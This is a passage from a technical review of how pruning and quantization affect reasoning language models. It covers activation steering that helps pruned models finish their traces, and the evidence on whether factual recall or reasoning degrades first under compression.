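$$h' = h + \alpha \, \bar n \, \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert},$$

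where *n̄* is the typical length of a hidden state in that layer and α sets the strength. They chose α on separate mathematics problems, so the test scores didn't influence it.

Within each model, directions computed at different sparsities were very similar (cosine similarity 0.78 to 0.98). Some similarity is expected between versions of the same network, but directions for an unrelated contrast matched less well in every comparison. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore compute one direction per model and use it at every sparsity. In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues found a related signal in unpruned models. A linear classifier can detect from the hidden states that a trace has become useless repetition.

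The direction controls stopping. Without steering, the 7B model at 60% sparsity finished 34% of its traces when writing programs, and its accuracy was 14.7%. Steering at strength 2 raised these figures to 58% and 16.3%, while steering at the same strength in the opposite direction lowered them to 2% and 1.1%.

The table compares steering with other remedies on the same model, using the steering strength chosen for that model. One of these remedies, No-Repeat, prevents the model from repeating any sequence of 32 tokens. SEAL, an earlier steering method, discourages reflection and changes of approach in general.

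| 7B model at 60% sparsity | MATH-500: accuracy | Finished | AIME 2025: accuracy | Finished | LiveCodeBench: accuracy | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70.2 | 78.2 | 22.5 | 43.3 | 14.7 | 34.2 |
| Forced to answer | 75.0 | – | 22.5 | – | 16.3 | – |
| No-Repeat | 69.3 | 80.9 | 22.5 | 48.3 | 14.7 | 50.0 |
| SEAL | 71.4 | 85.9 | 16.7 | 60.8 | 18.4 | 48.4 |
| Steering to an ending | 73.7 | 88.5 | 22.5 | 54.2 | 19.5 | 50.5 |
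| Uncompressed | 85.1 | 98.3 | 42.5 | 80.0 | 59.2 | 83.7 |

Steering helped most on code. On AIME, the model finished more often but didn't get more answers right. Across all six models and three tests at 60% sparsity, steering raised the share of finished traces by 11.2 points and accuracy by 3.7 points, and shortened outputs by 12.3%. Uncompressed models gained 1.6 points and wrote 4.4% less, so part of the benefit doesn't come from repairing the effects of pruning. Most individual gains are small compared with the noise. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated some tests with 16 samples per problem, the 7B model still gained 4.4 points on code at 60% sparsity, but its average gain on AIME across sparsities was not statistically significant.

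On MATH-500 at 60% sparsity, steering turned 26% of the 1.5B model's endless traces into correct answers, 36% of the 7B model's and 44% of the 14B model's. Rerunning the models without steering, to check how much a fresh attempt would achieve by itself, did so for 17%. For traces that had ended with a wrong answer, steering succeeded 31% of the time and a rerun 32%, so steering helps models finish but doesn't correct their mistakes. With steering, the 14B model scored 72.5, more than the 70.0 it would have scored from counting stated answers, so some of its endless traces had probably stalled on problems it could still solve.

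No-Repeat blocks only loops, so it isolates an effect that the broader repetition penalties tried after layer pruning could not. On the 7B model pruned to 50% by RAC, it raised the share of finished AIME traces from 32.5% to 79.2%, but accuracy only from 24.2% to 25.0%. It also made code worse, even in uncompressed models, probably because correct code also contains repetition. SEAL raised the share of finished traces about as much as the new method did overall, but lowered accuracy in 40 of 72 comparisons. This fits the earlier evidence that suppressing reflection also removes useful checks.

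Steering helps little once a model has collapsed. The 7B model pruned to 60% sparsity with RAC finished 1.7% of its AIME traces and solved none of the problems. Steering raised its accuracy to 6.7%, less than the 10.0% from forcing an answer. When pruned with Wanda and web text, the model finished no AIME traces, and steering raised its completion rate and accuracy to only 1.7% each. At 70% sparsity, even with OBC calibration, neither the 7B nor the 14B Qwen model solved any programming problems, with or without steering.

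Retraining can show how much of the performance loss comes from the weights themselves. Nguyen and colleagues trained small adapters on correct traces from the uncompressed 14B model, leaving the deleted weights at zero. This did no better than steering at 50% sparsity, but at 60% it raised the 7B model's code score from 14.7 to 33.4, though the 7B model was also learning from a stronger one.

The 14B model gives a cleaner test because it learned only from its own uncompressed version. At 60% sparsity, retraining raised its code score from 37.6 to 51.8, while steering raised it to 42.9. At 70%, retraining raised its MATH-500 score from 15.6 to 58.0, while steering reached 22.1 and forcing an answer reached 31.9. Much of the loss at 70% sparsity therefore came from something other than the model's failure to stop.

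## Whether reasoning fails before knowledge recall

A compressed model that answers worse may have lost facts stored in its weights or some of its ability to work through a problem. Researchers disagreed about which is lost first even before reasoning models appeared. *The Cost of Compression* (Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2023) studied the loss of stored knowledge. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues, 2024) reported that pruning harms the recall of facts before the use of information in the prompt. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) found that quantization harmed mathematics most.

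Studies of reasoning models also disagree. Zhang and colleagues, who compressed R1 and its distillations, conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning, so pruning should impair a model's recall of facts before its reasoning. But Wang and colleagues, who removed whole layers, and Lian and colleagues, who quantized Qwen3 models, found that reasoning scores can collapse while scores on general tests barely change.

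### Recall in the distilled 70B model

Zhang and colleagues measured recall with MuSiQue, whose questions each combine several simpler ones. An invented example, "In which country was the director of this film born?", requires knowing who directed the film and where that person was born. They asked 100 MuSiQue questions without supplying documents and scored the answers by exact match with the reference answer and by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words.

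The full R1 scored 17.0 on exact match, its 70B Llama distillation 13.3 and its 32B Qwen distillation 2.7. Their averages on the three reasoning tests were almost the same, at 83.1, 81.8 and 82.2. The compressed versions of the 70B model allow a more direct comparison. The table gives the change in each score as a share of the uncompressed score. (GPTAQ is a newer variant of GPTQ.)

| Version of the 70B model | AIME 2024 | MuSiQue exact match | MuSiQue F1 |
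|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | +2% | −23% | −16% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | −29% | −65% | −45% |
| 3-bit GPTAQ | −17% | −57% | −39% |
| 50% SparseGPT | −64% | −50% | −37% |
| 50% AlphaPruning | −59% | −60% | −43% |

Three-bit GPTQ removes no weights, yet in the table it lowered exact match more than SparseGPT, which removed half of them. GPTQ also harmed recall far more than mathematics, whereas SparseGPT harmed mathematics more. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern expected if recall depended on the number of weights, since pruning should then harm recall more than reasoning and quantization should largely spare it.

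The total number of bits doesn't explain the results either. A model with 4-bit weights stores less than half as much as one with half its weights at 16 bits, but its recall was better. Recall more likely depends on how much the compression disturbs each layer's output. Zhang and colleagues' advice to prefer quantization to pruning for tasks that need stored knowledge still holds at 4 bits. The 4-bit versions of the 70B model scored 10.3 to 12.0 on exact match, while the pruned versions scored 5.3 and 6.7.

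Pruning the 70B model in steps with SparseGPT gives the best evidence that recall can fail before reasoning. Between 30% and 40% sparsity, recall fell from 14 to 6 exact matches out of 100 questions, while the number of AIME problems solved fell only from 19 to 17. Between 40% and 50%, exact matches stayed at 6 and AIME fell to 8 problems. At 60%, both were zero. The drop of eight exact matches comes from a single run and is only about two or three standard errors, but it is probably real because the three-run averages at 50% sparsity also show recall falling by half.

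### What the smaller models can't show

The 32B model's exact match score was too low before compression to show a clear loss. It was 2.7 uncompressed, 2.3 with half the weights removed, 4.0 with 3-bit GPTQ and 5.7 with one 4-bit format. These scores differ by only a few questions, so the higher ones are not evidence that quantization added knowledge. The 7B and 8B models scored zero before compression, so this measure could not show a loss for them.

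Zhang and colleagues also cite the 4B model distilled from GPT-OSS. With 4-bit GPTQ, its exact match stayed at 4.0 while its AIME score fell from 36.7 to 26.7. These scores amount to four correct answers out of 100 and a loss of three AIME problems, which is too little evidence to show that quantization preserves knowledge. The model's exact match was also slightly higher than the 32B model's.

The comparison between R1 and its distillations is also weak evidence, because the distillations are fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models rather than smaller copies of R1. Most of their factual knowledge comes from Meta's and Alibaba's training data, so the gap between 13.3 and 2.7 may reflect that data as much as the number of weights. Testing the original Llama and Qwen models on the same questions would show how much distillation changed the scores.

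Comparing sizes within one family avoids part of this problem. From the 70B Llama distillation to the 8B one, F1 falls by 79% and the AIME score by 36%. From the 32B Qwen distillation to the 7B one, they fall by 67% and 27%. These drops suggest that larger models store more facts, as Zhang and colleagues argue. But the models were trained separately, so their differences don't predict what pruning does to a trained model.

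In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the two smallest models ten retrieved passages per question. The 7B model's F1 rose from 3.57 to 13.54, above the 32B model's 10.95 without passages. They infer that the smaller model lacks knowledge but can still reason over several facts. But the 32B model had no passages, so the experiment doesn't compare the two models' reasoning. Even with the passages, the 7B model matched the reference answer on only 2% of questions. The search may have missed the right passages, or the model may have combined the facts wrongly or worded a correct answer differently.

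MuSiQue can't isolate recall because answering its chained questions from memory takes both knowledge and reasoning. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the two as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both.

### Reasoning scores that fall first

As Wang and colleagues removed layers from Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT, its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU declined gradually, but its AIME 2024 score collapsed after they removed the first layer. The AIME score was close to zero once they had removed a tenth of the layers.

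Lian and colleagues found a similar gap in Qwen3-4B quantized to 3 bits with AWQ. Its average score fell by 26.8 points on six reasoning tests but by only 3.3 on three general tests, from 63.7 to 60.3. The general tests are HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage), PIQA (everyday physical common sense) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Only MMLU-Pro depends much on learned facts, and many of its questions also need reasoning.

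The 26.8-point loss is spread very unevenly. Scores fell by 56.7 points on AIME 2025 and 51 on the Python exercises of MBPP, but by only 5 on the school arithmetic of GSM8K, the same as on PIQA, which tests common sense. On these figures, simple multi-step reasoning is no more fragile than common sense.

With 4-bit GPTQ the order reversed, and the same model lost 0.9 points on the reasoning tests and 3.0 on the general ones. The 3.0-point loss is only 9 questions out of 300, so this reversal may be chance, but it wasn't the only one. Across the 4B and 30B Qwen3 models, the general average fell more than the reasoning average in six of the nine 4-bit versions, but in only one of the seven 3-bit versions. If reasoning tends to fail first, it does so only under severe quantization.

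### Guessing and difficulty

A model that knows nothing still scores about 25% on MMLU, because each question has four options. It scores close to zero on GSM8K, where it has to write a number. Dividing the compressed score by the original one therefore makes MMLU look sturdier than it is. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing level κ first:

$$c = \frac{a_{\text{compressed}} - \kappa}{a_{\text{original}} - \kappa}.$$

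The correction matters for the "knowledge bias" that von Rad, Cao and Geiger claim in *UniComp* (2026). They compressed ordinary instruction-following models and found that factual knowledge largely survived while reasoning degraded. The table shows how much of each ability remained after pruning, calculated from their scores.

| Model and pruning | MMLU, raw | MMLU above guessing | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
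|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 50% | 66% | 43% | 25% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT 50% | 79% | 64% | 48% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda 2:4 | 45% | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT 2:4 | 46% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda 50% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda 2:4 | 76% | 63% | 45% | 12% |

With the 2:4 pattern, the pruned Llama models seem to keep almost half their knowledge, but they score only two or three points above guessing, so they have lost nearly all their knowledge as well as their arithmetic. At 50% sparsity, the gap shrinks but doesn't close.

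Whether reasoning seems more fragile than knowledge recall can depend on how hard the reasoning test is. With half its weights removed, the Qwen model kept about nine-tenths of its ability on both MMLU, which tests knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests mathematical reasoning, but little more than half on the harder mathematics of MATH-500.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions can't explain every gap between benchmarks. NVIDIA's Minitron-Depth, made by removing half the layers of the same Llama model and retraining it by distillation, kept 99% of that model's MMLU score above the guessing level but only 39% of its GSM8K score. In Lian and colleagues' 3-bit AWQ results, subtracting the guessing level raises the loss on PIQA from 6% to 16%, still far below the 74% loss on AIME.

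Some of the apparent weakness of reasoning comes from the choice of calibration data, which influences what pruning preserves. When von Rad and colleagues pruned the Llama model using mathematics and science questions as calibration data instead of web text, its GSM8K score rose from 36.9 to 55, with no loss on the knowledge tests.

### Choosing an answer or writing one

MMLU and AIME also require different output. In the usual MMLU test, which Wang and colleagues used, the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four options. The model doesn't write anything, so it can't lose track of its reasoning or fail to stop. An AIME answer counts only if the model writes thousands of tokens and then finishes, and Nguyen and colleagues found that many failures of pruned models are traces that never end. A fall in the AIME score may therefore reflect weaker reasoning, failure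 to stop, or both.

The most systematic attempt to separate these influences comes from Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*. They damaged eight instruction-following models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in seven ways, including Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ. They posed each of 16 tasks in four formats: choosing among options, writing the bare answer, writing it inside a small piece of structured text (JSON), and writing it twice. After correcting for guessing, they modelled the remaining share of each ability as

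$$c(d) \approx e^{-n\,h(d)},$$

where *h* is the strength of the damage and *n* is the fragility of that task in that format.

Under compression, the typical *n* was 1.4 times as large for writing the bare answer as for choosing it, 2.1 times as large for writing it in JSON, and 6.5 times as large for writing it twice. If a compressed model keeps 80% of its ability to choose the right answer, the formula predicts that it keeps 0.8 to the power 1.4, or 73%, of its ability to write the answer, and only 23% of its ability to write it twice. All of these tasks require the same facts. Anyone comparing a multiple-choice knowledge test with a written reasoning test would therefore attribute this effect of answer format to reasoning.

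Within a single format, Wang and Bagci found that models lost some kinds of knowledge before others. The capitals of well-known countries were among the last things the models lost, while MMLU questions on history, nutrition, geography and psychology were more fragile than the average task. Models tended to lose facts they originally knew sooner if the answers were rarer in a large collection of web text. The fragility of arithmetic varied just as much, and each extra number in a sum made it more fragile in all 20 comparisons.

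The best predictor of which task failed first was the answer margin, the gap in log-probability between the right answer and the best wrong option before compression. If compression shifts these log-probabilities by random amounts, an answer survives if its margin is larger than the shift. This could explain the opposite findings in reasoning models. Few of the 70B model's MuSiQue answers were right even before compression, so the facts behind them may have been only weakly stored. AIME problems are near the limit of what an 8B model can solve, whereas it may answer many MMLU questions with a wide margin. Which scores fall first would then depend on how reliably the model did each task before compression, not on whether the task is labeled knowledge or reasoning.

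Wang and Bagci also rechecked earlier studies. Of the 13 published rankings they could recompute, nine reversed or had their differences shrink or vanish when they corrected for guessing or compared results within one format. In Marchisio and colleagues' results, the extra damage to mathematics vanished in three of five settings. In the study that introduced ShortGPT, summarization collapsed in the 7-billion-parameter models, but in the 13-billion-parameter models it lost 25 to 39%, less than the 55 to 61% that BoolQ, a yes/no question test, lost after the correction for guessing.

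When Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed 20% of a model's layers in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), its GSM8K score fell from 50.0 to 10.6, but its MMLU score held up even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering. Answer format therefore can't explain the gap, though a difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks might.

The shared ranking did not extend to long answers. Wang and Bagci tested four models on four tasks that need long answers, including GSM8K with written steps. Only 10 of the 16 task-model combinations ranked about the same under random noise and Wanda, below the three-quarters threshold they had set in advance. GSM8K became relatively more fragile under Wanda in three of the four models. None of the study's eight models was trained to write long traces, and answers in the main experiments were at most 32 tokens long. The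 study therefore explains much of the disagreement about ordinary models but leaves open whether long reasoning has a weakness of its own.

### Whether facts and reasoning depend on different layers

If recall and reasoning depended on different layers, layer pruning could remove one ability and spare the other. Song, Wang and colleagues argue for such a division in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and found that knowledge and retrieval depended mainly on the first few layers. On a key-value lookup test, removing an early layer lowered the score by up to 80 points, while removing a later one had almost no effect. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, removing any of several layers, such as 6, 23 and 35, lowered the score on GSM8K, a math reasoning test, sometimes by 50 points or more.

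The researchers scored the knowledge and retrieval tests by the probabilities the model assigned to given answers, but scored GSM8K by what the model wrote. When they tried both methods on the same MMLU questions, the middle and deep layers seemed important only when the model had to write its answers. The apparent separation of knowledge from reasoning may therefore be partly due to the difference in scoring methods.

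Two of their tests are easier to compare because both are multiple-choice. Performance on HellaSwag depended almost entirely on early layers, while performance on MathQA's word problems also fell when middle layers were removed. This suggests that the tasks differ somewhat, though the largest drops on MathQA were only 6 to 8 points. The comparison is also limited because HellaSwag tests common sense about everyday scenes more than recall of specific facts.

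Song and colleagues came closer to isolating recall by giving the Llama model science questions with and without supporting evidence in the prompt. Removing a layer did less harm when the prompt included the evidence, especially if the layer was in the middle or deep in the model. This suggests that later layers also take part in recall, because if only the early layers stored facts, evidence should have helped most when one of those was removed. However, evidence may also make questions easier in other ways.

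In the R1 distillation of the Llama model, GSM8K performance still depended heavily on early and middle layers, and the model was slightly more robust to the loss of deep ones. None of these experiments identified layers that engineers could remove while losing only factual recall.

### How to test recall and reasoning separately

A cleaner experiment would ask about the same facts singly and in chains. MuSiQue suits this because its questions are already built from simpler ones. An evaluator could choose chains whose individual facts the uncompressed model knows, and pose each in three ways:

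1. Ask for each fact separately.
2. Supply all the facts in the prompt and ask the chained question.
3. Ask the chained question with nothing supplied.

If the model recalls each fact with probability *r* and combines the facts correctly with probability *s*, and these events are independent, it answers a chain of two facts with probability *r*²*s*. In this invented example, two compressed models do almost equally badly on the chained question for different reasons:

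| Model | Single fact (*r*) | Facts supplied (*s*) | Chain from memory (*r*²*s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| Compressed, recall damaged | 73% | 95% | 51% |
| Compressed, reasoning damaged | 90% | 62% | 50% |

The way Zhang and colleagues mainly used MuSiQue gives only the last column. The formula also shows why chained questions exaggerate a loss of recall. In the second row, recall of single facts falls by 19%, but the chain score falls by a third.

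All three versions should require a short written answer, so that guessing and format affect them equally. The evaluator should count unfinished traces separately, because a model that never stops may still have recalled and combined every fact it needed. Testing longer chains would show whether damage grows with the number of steps. Testing both common and rare facts would show whether how well the model recalled a fact before compression affects which fails first, reasoning or recall. The test also needs many more questions than Zhang and colleagues used. With 100 questions and an initial exact match of 13.3, halving the model's recall would change only six or seven answers.
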